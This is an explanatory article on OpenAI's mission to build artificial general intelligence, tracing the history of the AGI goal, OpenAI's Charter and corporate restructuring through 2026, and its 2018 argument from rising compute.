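# OpenAI's mission to build artificial general intelligence, and the debate over whether machine-learning research should pursue it now

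## What general intelligence means in machine learning

OpenAI is an American company that began in 2015 as a non-profit research laboratory. Since 2018 it has said that its mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity, and that it will try to build it itself. Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, means an AI system able to do most of the intellectual work that people can do. No such system existed in 2018, and most researchers in OpenAI's field, machine learning, were not trying to build one. They worked on separate tasks, such as finding objects in photographs or translating between two languages, and measured their progress on each. Many of them thought AGI too distant or too vague to plan research around. OpenAI replied that the field had advanced fast enough to make AGI a serious possibility in the near term.

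The disagreement is older than OpenAI. AI's founders in the 1950s set out to build general intelligence, but most of their successors moved away from that goal.

### From a cat recogniser to a general-purpose model

Suppose someone wants a program that can tell whether a photograph shows a cat. Hand-written rules that look for pointed ears, whiskers and a tail soon fail, because cats curl up, turn their backs and sit behind curtains. In machine learning, the programmer instead collects, say, 100,000 photographs, labels each one "cat" or "no cat", and writes a program that adjusts itself until its answers match the labels.

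The usual program for this job is a neural network, which is in effect a very long formula with many adjustable numbers called parameters. It takes in the pixels of a photograph and gives a probability *p* that the photograph shows a cat. The parameters start out random, so *p* is worthless at first, and training improves them in small steps. For each photograph, the program calculates a penalty called the loss, which is commonly −log *p* if there is a cat and −log(1 − *p*) if there is none. If the photograph does show a cat, the loss is about 0.7 when *p* is 0.5 and 4.6 when *p* is 0.01. The program then uses calculus to find the slope of the average loss *L* with respect to each parameter *w*, and replaces *w* with *w* − η·∂*L*/∂*w*, where η is a small step size. After many repetitions, the network gives mostly right answers without anyone having written down what a cat looks like.

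Deep learning is machine learning that uses neural networks with many layers. Each layer works on the output of the one before. In a cat recogniser, the early layers tend to respond to edges and patches of colour, and the later ones to fur, ears and whole faces.

Researchers compare two recognisers using a benchmark, which is a fixed task with shared data and a score. Here the data might be 10,000 photographs not used to train either program, and the score would be the share each gets right. A program that gets 9,700 right beats one that gets 9,500. The scores don't show whether either program could recognise a dog.

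The cat recogniser is a specialised system, or narrow AI. It outputs only the number *p*, so it cannot translate a sentence. A training method can be general even if every system it produces is narrow. The method used to train the cat recogniser will also produce a translator if the programmer supplies pairs of sentences instead of photographs, but the translator will be a second specialised system that cannot recognise cats.

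A large language model, by contrast, is trained mostly to predict the next word in an enormous body of text, which includes French novels beside their English versions, computer code with comments, and a lot of writing about cats. A network that predicts all of this well has learned a good deal about each of them. The same model can then translate and write code, and if it was also trained on images, it can find the cat in a photograph. It is a general-purpose model, meaning a single trained model that people use for many tasks without anyone having built it separately for each.

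Compute is the amount of calculation needed to train or run a model. For language models, a common rule of thumb is that training takes six arithmetic operations per parameter for each word (strictly, each word or piece of a word) of training text. Training a network with one billion parameters on 20 billion words therefore takes about 1.2 × 10²⁰ operations. Doubling both the size of the network and the amount of text quadruples the compute. Scaling means improving models mainly by using larger networks, more data and more compute, rather than by inventing new methods.

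### Generality as a matter of degree

Specialised systems can differ widely in breadth, as two IBM machines show. Deep Blue beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. Watson beat two champions of the television quiz *Jeopardy!* in 2011, answering questions about almost anything. In *Mapping the Landscape of Human-Level Artificial General Intelligence*, Adams, Arel and colleagues (2012) classed both as narrow. Deep Blue could do nothing but play chess unless it was substantially reprogrammed. To move Watson into insurance or call-centre work, engineers would have had to reprogram much of it and score new data by hand. They judged that both machines lacked the common sense of a typical five-year-old. That seems fair, but Watson was plainly broader than Deep Blue, and a present-day language model is far broader than Watson.

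Breadth also differs from skill. Deep Blue played chess better than any person alive, while an average office clerk does hundreds of things passably. The AI researcher Ben Goertzel, who did much to popularize the term AGI, has proposed a formal definition that separates the generality of a system's intelligence from its degree, and concedes that no real system will ever be totally general. The Stanford computer scientist Nils Nilsson took a similar view in *The Quest for Artificial Intelligence* (2010), placing machines, animals and people along several continua of intelligence without sharp breaks.

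If that is right, AGI is a region towards one end of a scale, with no natural boundary. Whether a system has reached it depends on how many tasks count and how well the system must do them, and definitions of AGI differ on both. Superintelligence, AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual work, lies further along the scale. The statistician I. J. Good gave the classic reason for expecting it to follow AGI. Designing machines is itself intellectual work, so in 1965 he predicted that a machine better than people at all such work would design still better machines and set off an "intelligence explosion".

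### The founders' goal and the retreat from it

The name "artificial intelligence" comes from a funding proposal by McCarthy, Minsky and colleagues (1955), *A Proposal for the Dartmouth Summer Research Project on Artificial Intelligence*. They asked for support for ten people to work for two months at Dartmouth College in New Hampshire. They conjectured that people could, in principle, describe learning and all other parts of intelligence exactly enough for a machine to simulate them. They wanted machines to use language, form concepts, solve problems then reserved for people, and improve themselves, and they expected a significant advance on at least one of these within the summer. According to Wikipedia's *Dartmouth workshop*, a Rockefeller Foundation officer doubted that there would be money for such a visionary project, but the foundation paid part of the cost.

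In the proposal, McCarthy and colleagues thought the main obstacle was people's inability to write programs that made full use of computers' capacity, rather than the capacity itself. Scaling is based on nearly the opposite view.

The optimism lasted for more than a decade. Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, two of the field's pioneers, wrote a program called the General Problem Solver, and in 1957 Simon forecast that machines would "in a visible future" handle the same range of problems as the human mind. Ten years later Marvin Minsky, one of the Dartmouth proposers, predicted that the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be substantially solved "within a generation". In *How do we know how smart AI systems are?*, Mitchell (2023) calls this forecast clearly overoptimistic. The General Problem Solver treated all problem-solving as turning one expression into another by a set of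 permitted steps, but most of what people do does not fit that form.

In Britain, the mathematician James Lighthill reported in 1973 that the field had not delivered what it had promised, and the government cut its support for most university groups. In the United States, the Defense Department's research agency moved money towards projects with a definite military use. Researchers adapted, and Nilsson (1995), in *Eye on the Prize*, described a major shift from general-purpose programs to "performance programs", which were highly competent but only in one area of expertise. By the 1990s, according to Wikipedia's *Artificial general intelligence*, researchers avoided the phrase "human level" for fear of looking like dreamers, while work on specific sub-problems brought them verifiable results, commercial uses and academic respect.

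This retreat produced many of the statistical methods of modern AI, including neural networks, so it is hard to call it a plain mistake. Not everyone agrees that researchers lost their ambition. Brooks (2018), a roboticist at MIT for much of this period, thought that the goal of human-level intelligence had drawn most people into the field for its first sixty years, and that they had fallen short because the goal is very hard.

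John McCarthy, the first of the Dartmouth proposers, was less forgiving. In *From Here to Human-Level AI*, he complained that slow progress and the demand for useful products had "led many to mistakenly redefine AI", sometimes in ways that ruled out human-level AI altogether because they left people to do parts of the task that the machine should do. *From Where AI Is Now to Human-Level AI*, his abstract for a 1998 lecture, uses nearly the same words and adds that such redefinitions hold back progress, "especially by students".

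McCarthy had a technical reason for the complaint. In almost all AI work, he observed, a person decides in advance which facts matter, and the program reasons only within those limits. A machine at human level would have to decide for itself what is relevant. His example was a physics exam that asks how to find the height of a building with a barometer. The expected answer is to measure the air pressure at the top and bottom and calculate the height from the difference. But a student might propose dropping the barometer from the roof and timing its fall, comparing its shadow with the building's, or offering it to the janitor in exchange for the figure. Grading these answers requires knowledge of falling bodies, shadows and janitors, and no one could have listed all of that beforehand. On this view, a researcher could keep improving programs that work within preset limits forever without getting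 closer to general intelligence.

McCarthy hoped to solve the problem by extending mathematical logic, which he thought had given AI its best results by then. Current language models can grade the janitor answer, but they use neural networks trained on large amounts of text rather than an extension of logic.

Nilsson (2008), *Human-Level Artificial Intelligence & Cognitive Science*, a set of slides from a Stanford lecture, lists fields from genomics to geology in which people were using AI tools, but complains that little work was under way towards human-level AI. Nilsson had already tried to shame colleagues into taking that aim literally in a 2005 article, "Human-Level Artificial Intelligence? Be Serious!". Its central proposal, reprinted in the Foresight Institute's *robo habilis*, was an "employment test" that would measure progress by the fraction of ordinary human jobs that machines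 can do acceptably. The sample list included paralegal, computer programmer, dishwasher, roofer's helper, and marriage and family counsellor. Nilsson expected even colleagues who shared the goal to protest that this was far too difficult, and planned to reply, "Just what do you think human-level AI means?"

Nilsson saw that a thousand specialised machines, one for each job, could pass the test without any of them being general. In the same article, he therefore argued against automating jobs with special-purpose systems and for a single "educable" system that could learn any job. Adams and colleagues quote this passage as a statement of their own goal. OpenAI's Charter, its 2018 statement of principles, also defines AGI by work, but requires it to outperform people at most economically valuable work.

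### A new name for the old goal

By the early 2000s, "AI" so commonly meant specialised systems that people still pursuing the original goal of general intelligence needed another term. *Who coined the term “AGI”?* (Goertzel, 2011) traces the new term to about 2002, when Goertzel and Cassio Pennachin were editing a book on machines with broad abilities at the human level and beyond. Its working title, "Real AI", was too provocative, so Goertzel asked friends for suggestions. Shane Legg, who had worked for Goertzel and later co-founded DeepMind, proposed "Artificial General Intelligence". Goertzel did not love the phrase but preferred it to the alternatives. "Strong AI" already had a different meaning in philosophy, the claim that a machine which behaves as if it has a mind really has one. It also implied that everybody else's AI was weak.

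Goertzel learned some years later that Mark Gubrud, a researcher in Maryland, had used the term "artificial general intelligence" before Legg, in a 1997 article on future technologies and their dangers. Gubrud meant systems that could replace human brains in work such as running a factory, analysing intelligence data or planning a battle. His is the earliest use Goertzel knew of, but the term spread because Legg suggested it independently and Goertzel promoted it.

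A small community formed around the term AGI. It held its own conferences and, in October 2009, a workshop in Knoxville, Tennessee, to draw up a road map. Adams and colleagues reported on the workshop, writing that the AI movement had "largely settled for" narrow systems and presenting AGI research as a return to the early aim. They could not agree on a detailed way to measure progress towards AGI, and counted nearly as many designs for one as there were researchers. The wider field had little reason to follow them at that point. Within a decade, the US Congress had taken up the difference between narrow and general intelligence. The House Committee on Science, Space, and Technology announced a session on it in its *Hearing Charter* (2018), with OpenAI's co-founder Greg Brockman among the witnesses.

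### Three questions that people run together

Much of the argument over OpenAI's mission is confusing because "should researchers pursue AGI now?" can mean at least three things: could AGI come soon, is it a good goal for research, and is it acceptable to build? A person can answer yes to any one of these and no to the others.

Evidence about the speed of progress is useful for predicting whether AGI could come soon, but much less useful for deciding whether AGI is a good goal. McCarthy wanted researchers to aim at human-level AI, though he believed it needed new ideas and might take five years or five hundred. Someone else might expect AGI within a decade and still think the quickest way to get there is to work on vision, language and planning separately, with a benchmark for each.

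Pat Hayes and Ken Ford, two AI researchers in Florida, rejected the goal regardless of timing. They argued that aeroplanes fly without imitating birds, that machines already beat people at many things, and that "human cognition is not in short supply". Nilsson replied that researchers would pursue human-level AI anyway, because machines would be cheaper than employees and scientists want to understand the brain. His prediction has held up well, but it is a weaker answer to Hayes and Ford. It explains why people will want such machines, but not whether the field should organise itself around them.

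Whether building AGI is acceptable depends on what it would do to people and who would control it. In 1987 the mathematician Jack Schwartz described fears that dictators or small oligarchies might use AI to rule through robot armies and police, without needing anyone's consent. Good's forecast was conditional on the machine being docile enough to tell people how to keep it under control. People who agree that AGI is near can still disagree about whether to build it. A laboratory that expects AGI in ten years may decide that it should build it first, and carefully, while a critic who accepts the same forecast may decide that ten years is too little time to learn how to control such a system and that no laboratory should build one yet.

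## What OpenAI has committed itself to, from 2015 to 2026

In its founding announcement of 11 December 2015, OpenAI (2015) described itself as a non-profit research company whose goal was to "advance digital intelligence" in the way most likely to benefit humanity as a whole. The term AGI does not appear in the announcement, but it entered OpenAI's mission in 2018 and has stayed there. Much else has changed since then, including who may profit from AGI, how much research OpenAI expects to publish and what its leaders say about rivals.

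### The 2015 announcement

Greg Brockman, formerly chief technology officer of the payments company Stripe, and Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's first research director, signed the announcement. They wrote that people had once thought solving tasks such as chess would lead to human-level intelligence, but the solutions, such as searching through a huge number of moves, turned out to be much less general than hoped. Deep learning had since produced outstanding results in recognising objects, translating and understanding speech, though the systems of 2015 still had "impressive but narrow capabilities". Brockman and Sutskever expected researchers to keep reducing these limits until, in the extreme case, AI matched people at virtually every intellectual task. They gave no date because AI's history had been too full of surprises.

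They were also vague about OpenAI's own role. They thought that once human-level AI came within reach, the world would need a leading research institution that could put a good outcome for everyone above its own interests, and they hoped to grow OpenAI into one. Such an institution might build human-level AI itself, or advise and watch over others who did.

The promises about money were more definite. OpenAI would be "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return" and would build value for everyone rather than for shareholders. Its donors included its co-chairs, Sam Altman and Elon Musk, as well as Brockman, the investors Reid Hoffman and Peter Thiel, and Amazon's cloud-computing business. The donors had committed $1 billion, though OpenAI expected to spend only a tiny fraction of it in the next few years. ProPublica's *Openai Inc*, which collects data from the non-profit's tax returns,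 shows contributions of about $130 million for 2016 to 2019. The announcement set no schedule for the donations, so the difference alone does not mean that a promise was broken. But OpenAI's spending rose from $11 million in 2016 to $52 million in 2018, and if donations had continued at the same rate, they could not have paid for what it wanted to do next.

OpenAI said that it would strongly encourage its researchers to publish papers, blog posts and code, and that it would collaborate freely with other institutions and share any patents with the world. It also wanted AI to be widely distributed, but the wording differs between two copies of the announcement. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, posted one copy on the day of the announcement (Conn, 2015, *OpenAI Announced*). In that copy, AI should be as broadly and evenly distributed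 "as is possible safely". On OpenAI's own site, the sentence now ends "as possible". At least one early version therefore made wide distribution conditional on safety.

### The 2018 Charter

OpenAI first published its Charter in April 2018, according to Willison (2026), a software developer who has tracked the company's changing language. The short document contains a mission statement and four principles, and most later arguments about what OpenAI owes the public draw on it.

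In the Charter, OpenAI says its mission is to ensure that AGI benefits all of humanity, and defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". By this definition, a program that helps a lawyer draft contracts faster is not AGI, because the lawyer still runs the job. A system that only equals people is not AGI either, because it must outperform them. OpenAI did not specify whether "most" refers to occupations, hours or wages, so whether a system that did all office work better than people but could not lay bricks or wash a patient met the definition would depend on how one counted. The wording also mattered commercially, because for years a clause in Microsoft's contract with OpenAI made some of Microsoft's rights depend on whether OpenAI had achieved AGI.

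OpenAI then states that it will "attempt to directly build safe and beneficial AGI", which is the biggest change from 2015. It adds that it will also consider its mission fulfilled if its work helps others achieve this. Building AGI is therefore a means to the mission, and OpenAI could in principle succeed without building it, or build it and still fail. Not For Private Gain (2026), a coalition that has criticised OpenAI's corporate changes, complains that the company sometimes describes its mission simply as building AGI.

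Under the principle of broadly distributed benefits, OpenAI commits to use any influence it has over how AGI is deployed for the benefit of all, and to avoid enabling uses that harm humanity or "unduly concentrate power". It declares that its primary fiduciary duty, a legal duty to put someone else's interests first, is to humanity. In the same paragraph, OpenAI says it expects to need substantial resources and promises to minimise conflicts of interest among employees and stakeholders that could hinder broad benefit. It does not repeat its 2015 statement that it is free of any need for financial return, or mention being a non-profit.

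Under long-term safety, OpenAI promises to do the research needed to make AGI safe and to encourage other developers to adopt it. In a stop-and-assist clause, it also promises that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" comes close to building AGI first, OpenAI will stop competing with that project and start helping it. OpenAI made this promise because it feared that the last stage of AGI development might become a race without time for safety precautions. It suggests that a typical trigger might be a better-than-even chance that the project will succeed within two years.

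So if a careful rival had a 60% chance of reaching AGI within two years, OpenAI would be expected to drop its own effort and help, but at 40% it could go on competing. This is an unusual promise for a company, because it means helping a competitor to win. It is also loose, since the two-year figure is only an example and OpenAI would settle the details case by case. The Charter names nobody to estimate the probability or judge whether the rival shares the right values, so in practice OpenAI would do both. It also does not cover cases where several laboratories are equally close, which is when a race would be hardest to stop.

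The third principle, technical leadership, is in tension with the stop-and-assist clause. OpenAI argues that it must be at the cutting edge to deal with AGI's effects on society, because "policy and safety advocacy alone would be insufficient". The principle and the clause are compatible, but the clause applies only when OpenAI has fallen behind, which OpenAI is meant to do everything it can to avoid.

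The last principle is cooperation with other research and policy institutions, and it revised OpenAI's position on openness. OpenAI was still publishing most of its research, but it expected to publish less in future because of safety and security concerns, and it expected sharing research on safety, policy and standards to become more important. In 2015 it had made no exception for safety or security. The Charter also omits the promise about patents.

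### From non-profit to public benefit corporation

Eleven months later, in "OpenAI LP", OpenAI (2019) announced a new company that could offer investors a return while the original non-profit controlled it. OpenAI had decided to scale much faster than planned and wanted billions of dollars for computing and staff. It capped first-round investors' returns at 100 times their investment, so someone who put in $10 million could receive at most $1 billion, and anything above that belonged to the non-profit. OpenAI expected to set lower caps in later rounds.

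Investors and employees signed agreements accepting that the new company's first duty was to the Charter, even if this cost them some or all of their stake. Only a minority of the non-profit's board could hold a stake at any one time, and members with a stake could not vote on decisions where investors' interests might conflict with the mission. OpenAI also restated the stop-and-assist promise, saying it was willing to merge with a value-aligned organisation even if its investors then received little or nothing.

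In December 2024 OpenAI proposed going much further by having a public benefit corporation run the business while the non-profit turned to charitable work in health care, education and science. A public benefit corporation is a for-profit company that must consider a stated public purpose as well as its shareholders. After talks with the attorneys general of California and Delaware, OpenAI (2025) announced in May 2025, in *Evolving OpenAI's structure*, that the non-profit would keep control after all. The new corporation would have the same mission, but investors' returns would no longer be capped.

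Altman told employees that the ceiling on investors' returns had made sense when one AGI effort looked likely to dominate, but not "in a world of many great AGI companies", and that ordinary stock was simpler. The first reason is weak. If competition keeps profits modest, a ceiling of 100 times their investment costs the first investors very little. The ceiling matters mainly if one company earns enormous returns, and OpenAI had promised the surplus to the non-profit in that case.

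OpenAI completed its restructuring on 28 October 2025. It made 20 concessions to avoid a legal challenge from the two attorneys general. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025) compares these with the earlier arrangements. When deciding on safety and security, the corporation's directors must consider only the mission, not shareholders' interests. The non-profit alone appoints those directors. The non-profit's Safety and Security Committee can halt the release of a model even if OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow it. The corporation also had to adopt the Charter as its principles for carrying out the mission.

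Not For Private Gain found this much better than the proposal of December 2024 but weaker than the structure it replaced. The non-profit previously managed the business and had the right to govern AGI once it existed. Now its only special rights over AGI are its powers over safety decisions and directors. The coalition also notes that the Charter is not part of the corporation's certificate of incorporation, and argues that OpenAI would have to put the stop-and-assist clause there to bind the corporation legally.

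The legal forms so far are as follows.

| Period | Legal form | Who is in control | What investors can earn |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2015–2019 | Non-profit | Its own board | Nothing; donors pay for the work |
| 2019–2025 | Capped-profit company under the non-profit | The non-profit's board | Up to a ceiling, 100 times the investment in the first round |
| Since October 2025 | Public benefit corporation (OpenAI Group PBC) under the OpenAI Foundation | The foundation appoints the directors and can block unsafe releases | No ceiling |

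The OpenAI Foundation is the original non-profit under a new name. At the restructuring it received about 26% of the corporation's stock. By the end of 2025 its stock and rights to further shares were worth about $167 billion, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026). A year earlier its net assets had been $14 million. The foundation's power comes from its right to appoint directors rather than the size of its holding, and depends on whether the foundation acts independently. Nearly all its directors also sit on the corporation's board. The head of the safety committee does not, and the attorneys general required at least one more director who does not. The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano took that place in September 2026, which brought the number to two of the foundation's eleven directors, according to the *OpenAI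 Report Card*, an assessment by critics of the company.

The next change may be a stock-market listing. OpenAI said on 8 June 2026 that it had filed confidential paperwork for one but had not decided when to go ahead (O'Brien, 2026, *OpenAI files confidential SEC paperwork for IPO*). The filing did not change OpenAI's legal form. Not For Private Gain has asked the company to confirm that the foundation would keep its powers after a listing.

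### The mission in the tax returns

American charities must briefly describe their mission in a yearly tax return. Willison (2026) explains in *The evolution of OpenAI's mission statement* that the tax authority can use this description to judge whether a charity is keeping to its purpose. Willison compared the descriptions in the OpenAI non-profit's returns for 2016 to 2024. OpenAI had put AGI into its Charter in 2018, but the term first appeared in these descriptions in the 2024 return.

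In its return for 2016, OpenAI repeated the goal from its founding announcement. It added that it wanted to help the world build safe AI technology, and that it was trying to build AI as part of a larger community and would openly share its plans. It removed the part about community and open plans from the return for 2018, the year it predicted in its Charter that it would publish less. The return for 2020 was the last to use the phrase "digital intelligence". For 2021, OpenAI wrote that its mission was to "build general-purpose artificial intelligence that benefits humanity", and that it would develop and deploy safe AI itself, instead of helping the world build it. The only change for 2022 was to add "safely" before "benefits humanity", and the text stayed the same for 2023.

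In its tax return for 2024, OpenAI cut all of this to a single sentence about ensuring that AGI benefits all of humanity. The new sentence omitted the word "safely" and the claim, which OpenAI had made since its first day, that it was free from any need for financial return. Altman signed the tax return on 17 November 2025, about three weeks after the restructuring.

Alnoor Ebrahim, a Tufts University professor who studies non-profit accountability, was the first to notice the deletion. According to *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years*, a Fortune article by Gioino (2026), Ebrahim took it as a signal that OpenAI now ranked profits above the safety of its products. The word "safely" had been in only two earlier returns, those for 2022 and 2023, not in all of them as Gioino writes. But the mission statement in every return before 2024 had mentioned "safe" AI technology,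 so the shorter version did remove the subject entirely.

The new mission sentence closely follows the wording of OpenAI's 2018 Charter, though. The tax return that contains it, *Return of Organization Exempt From Income Tax*, also still refers to AI that "safely benefits humanity" in its account of the year's activities. The deletion is therefore poor evidence that OpenAI had stopped caring about safety. Ebrahim's other objection is stronger, because neither the foundation's mission nor the corporation's now mentions safety, which makes it harder to hold their boards to it. The attorneys general required directors to consider only the mission in safety decisions, but this helps only if directors accept that an unsafe AGI would not benefit humanity. Most people would accept that in general, but directors could still disagree about how much risk is compatible with benefit in a particular case,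 and the mission sentence gives no guidance on this.

### The principles and the plan of 2026

On 26 April 2026 OpenAI published *Our principles* (Altman, 2026), which keeps the mission sentence and sets out five principles: democratization, empowerment, universal prosperity, resilience and adaptability. Democratization means resisting the concentration of power, giving everyone access to AI, and making key decisions about AI through democratic processes rather than leaving them to AI laboratories alone. Empowerment means giving users wide freedom while limiting harm. Universal prosperity requires a great deal of computing infrastructure and perhaps new economic models. Resilience covers defences that no single laboratory can provide, such as protection against engineered diseases. Adaptability means that OpenAI may change its positions as it learns more, for example by trading some empowerment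 for more resilience.

The concern about concentrated power comes directly from the Charter, and the wish for wide distribution goes back to 2015. In 2015 OpenAI promised to share papers, code and patents, but in 2026 Altman mostly promises access to AI systems and the computing power to run them. In a letter of May 2025, Altman wrote that many people around OpenAI in its early days had thought only a few trusted people should have AI, though OpenAI told the public something different at the time.

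Altman's principles also include "iterative deployment", or releasing AI in steps so that society can adapt to each level of capability before the next arrives. OpenAI arrived at this approach after hesitating to release GPT-2, an early language model. Altman now calls the worry about GPT-2 misplaced but considers the strategy one of the most important things the company has worked out.

Altman's April text omits the Charter's definition of AGI, its fiduciary duty to humanity, its argument that OpenAI must be at the cutting edge, and its stop-and-assist clause. The closest replacement for that clause is Altman's expectation that OpenAI will at times need to work with governments, international agencies and "other AGI efforts" to solve serious safety problems "before proceeding further with our work". Unlike the clause, this could apply when OpenAI is in the lead, but OpenAI would give up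 much less. It would pause, cooperate and then carry on with its own project, whereas under the clause it would stop competing and help someone else finish.

Altman promised in the same text to be transparent about when, how and why OpenAI's operating principles change, but he gave no reason for leaving the clause out. The omission does not repeal the clause. In September 2026 Not For Private Gain found the Charter still on OpenAI's website with the clause intact, as the agreements with the attorneys general require, though OpenAI had given little public sign of how it now regarded the obligation. OpenAI therefore has two sets of principles. It presents the Charter as the principles it uses to carry out its mission, but in a policy agenda of June 2026, OpenAI (2026) wrote that five core principles, the ones from April, guide its work.

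OpenAI's most concrete statement of what it now intends to build came on 8 June 2026, the day it announced its stock-market filing. *Built for broad benefit* (Altman and Pachocki, 2026) divides the company's history into three phases. OpenAI began by doing research towards AGI. In 2019 it described itself as working only on new technology, "not commercial products", and hoped to create safe AGI before working out how to earn a return. It then became a product company, selling its systems and learning from how people used them. In the third phase, now beginning, Altman and Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, want to make advanced AI abundant, cheap and easy enough for every person and organisation to benefit from it.

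They set three goals. The first is to build an automated AI researcher, a system that speeds up and increasingly automates AI research. They think that by March 2028 AI systems working alongside OpenAI's researchers may do a significant fraction of its research. They argue that safety also depends on automating research, because they expect to need AI's help to make enough progress on alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what people intend. The second goal is to speed up science and economic growth while sharing the gains widely. The third is to "give everyone on Earth a personal AGI".

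A personal AGI is hard to reconcile with the Charter's definition. In 2018 AGI meant highly autonomous systems that outperform people at most valuable work, and its arrival might end a race between laboratories. In the June plan it is also something like a household service. Altman and Pachocki write that automating everything would be unfulfilling and dangerous, and that people should keep choosing goals and making judgements. A system could meet the Charter's definition and still take instructions from its owner, so the two texts do not strictly contradict each other. But if everyone on Earth had a system that outperformed people at most paid work, employers would have little economic reason to hire people for that work. Altman and Pachocki write that everyone should have "an opportunity for a meaningful share in the prosperity AI creates", but they do not explain what that opportunity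 would be.

Altman and Pachocki also support an international organisation to coordinate the leading AI efforts, which they say OpenAI has long wanted. It should let the world act together, including by slowing the development of the most advanced AI when safety work needs time to catch up. They observe that commercial and national competition is hard to escape, which is close to the worry behind the Charter's stop-and-assist clause. Under that clause, OpenAI would have to decide on its own to give way to a careful rival. An international body could instead slow every laboratory at once, so that careful ones would not lose ground to reckless ones, but governments and companies would first have to agree to create it and give it that power. Altman and Pachocki name no conditions under which OpenAI would slow down alone in the meantime.

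## OpenAI's argument that rapid progress makes the goal timely

In 2018, the year of its Charter, OpenAI made its public case for expecting AGI soon. Greg Brockman presented it to Congress on 26 June, at the hearing recorded in the House Committee on Science, Space, and Technology's *Artificial Intelligence* (2018). Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's research director, gave a fuller version at the AI Frontiers Conference on 9 November, saying that OpenAI had reviewed the past six years of the field and concluded that "near term AGI should be taken as a serious possibility". According to Synced's *OpenAI Founder*, a news report on the talk, many AI experts still considered AGI a far-fetched fantasy.

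The six years began with AlexNet, a neural network that Sutskever helped to train in 2012. It sorted photographs into categories far better than any earlier method.

### The talk of November 2018

Sutskever mainly argued that deep learning had "repeatedly and rapidly broken through 'insurmountable' barriers", citing results in image recognition, translation, image generation and games.

Researchers measured progress in image recognition on ImageNet, a benchmark in which a program sorts photographs into 1,000 categories. The program makes an error if the right category is not among its five guesses for a photograph. The best error rate fell from 26% in 2011 to 3.1% in 2016. In his written evidence to Congress, *Testimony of Mr. Greg Brockman*, Brockman put people's error rate on this test at about 5%. But more than a hundred of the categories are dog breeds, so a person can see clearly what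 is in a picture and still fail to name its category.

For translation, Sutskever used BLEU, a score for how closely a machine's translation matches a person's. A program calculates the fraction of the machine's words that also appear in the human version (*p*₁), then does the same for runs of two, three and four words (*p*₂, *p*₃ and *p*₄). The score is 100 × *B* × (*p*₁*p*₂*p*₃*p*₄)^¼, where *B* is 1, or less if the machine's version is shorter than the human one. If the person wrote "the cat sat on the mat near the door" and the machine wrote "the cat lay on the mat near the door", the four fractions are 8/9, 6/8, 4/7 and 3/6, and the score is 66. A machine that wrote "ate" instead of "lay" would also score 66, and a good translation in different words might score close to zero. Researchers pool the counts over thousands of sentences, which evens out some of these distortions.

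On a standard English-to-French translation test, the best BLEU score rose from 37 in 2014 to 45 in 2018. That is a large gain for four years, but no BLEU score corresponds to the level of a good human translator, so the scores do not measure how far systems still were from that level.

Sutskever also showed images generated by neural networks. In a generative adversarial network, one network makes images while a second classifies images as real or generated, and training improves both. Brockman described the best results of 2014 as low-resolution pictures of fake people, and those of 2017 as faces that people had trouble distinguishing from real ones. By the time of the talk, BigGAN could produce varied and detailed images of 512 by 512 pixels.

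The game-playing programs used reinforcement learning, in which a program plays many games and is trained to favour the moves that led to wins. Brockman's list included Atari games such as *Breakout* in 2013, the board game Go in 2015, and *Dota 2*, a video game for two teams of five. OpenAI's *Dota 2* program, OpenAI Five, played 180 years' worth of games against itself every day and had reached a semi-professional level by June 2018. An earlier OpenAI program had beaten professionals in a one-on-one version of the game. OpenAI Five lost both of its matches at the world championships that August, so deep learning had not quite overcome this barrier when Sutskever spoke.

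Brockman said that unsupervised learning, robust classification, reasoning and abstraction remained open problems. Unsupervised learning is learning from raw data, such as unlabelled photographs. A classifier is robust if odd changes to its input do not fool it, and classifiers in 2018 were easy to fool. Brockman told the House Committee on Science, Space, and Technology that an attacker could print a patch, stick it on a stop sign and make a self-driving car's vision system mistake the sign for another object. Reasoning means reaching a conclusion through several linked steps, and abstraction means recognising the same idea in situations that look different.

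Lawyers and engineers use reasoning and abstraction all day, and a system without these abilities could not do most intellectual work. Sutskever inferred that researchers might overcome the remaining barriers as quickly as they had the earlier ones, but he did not guarantee it.

### The 300,000-fold rise in compute

Sutskever attributed much of this progress to compute, which had risen 300,000-fold in the largest experiments. The number comes from OpenAI's *AI and compute* (2018), in which Dario Amodei and Danny Hernandez, then both at OpenAI, estimated the compute used to train a series of well-known systems. They plotted the results in a graph, *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero*, using petaflop/s-days as the unit. One petaflop/s-day is the work of a machine that does 10¹⁵ operations a second for a day, or roughly 10²⁰ operations.

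To estimate AlexNet's training compute, for example, Amodei and Hernandez started from its training time of five to six days on two graphics chips (GPUs), each capable of 0.00158 petaflops (1.58 × 10¹² operations a second). They assumed that the chips ran at a third of their top speed, which gives 2 × 0.00158 × 5.5 × 0.33, or about 0.006 petaflop/s-days. Counting the network's operations directly gave nearly the same answer. For AlphaGo Zero, a 2017 DeepMind program that learned Go only by playing against itself, Carey (2018) uses a figure of about 1,860 petaflop/s-days in *Interpreting AI compute trends*, a little over 300,000 times as much as AlexNet.

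A 300,000-fold rise is about 18.2 doublings. At 3.4 months each, they took about 62 months, or just over five years. Moore's law, the long-run growth in the power of computer chips, is commonly put at one doubling every two years, which would give only about a sixfold rise over the same period. OpenAI gives sevenfold for this comparison, and Brockman told Congress twelvefold, but all these figures are far below 300,000. Brockman was using the first version of the study, which took doubling times of 18 months for Moore's law and 3.5 months for AI, as quoted in AI Impacts' *Trend in compute used in training for headline AI results* (2018).

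Faster chips explain only part of the rise. According to Amodei and Hernandez, the main cause was that researchers kept finding ways to train one network on more chips at once and were willing to pay for them. Between 2012 and 2014, most results on the graph used one to eight GPUs, and between 2014 and 2016 the large ones used 10 to 100. OpenAI later extended the graph back to 1959 and found that compute had doubled about every two years until 2012. The field's booms and busts barely show in that earlier trend.

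The 300,000-fold rise also compares an image recogniser with a Go player, and it is not a measure of the compute behind the other results in Sutskever's talk. ResNet, which helped bring down the ImageNet error rate, took 0.117 petaflop/s-days of compute, about 20 times as much as AlexNet. An influential translation network that Sutskever helped create in 2014 took about 0.09, and the transformer, a better translation network from 2017 and the basis of later language models, took 0.089. OpenAI lists the transformer and the first generative adversarial networks among several important results that needed only modest compute.

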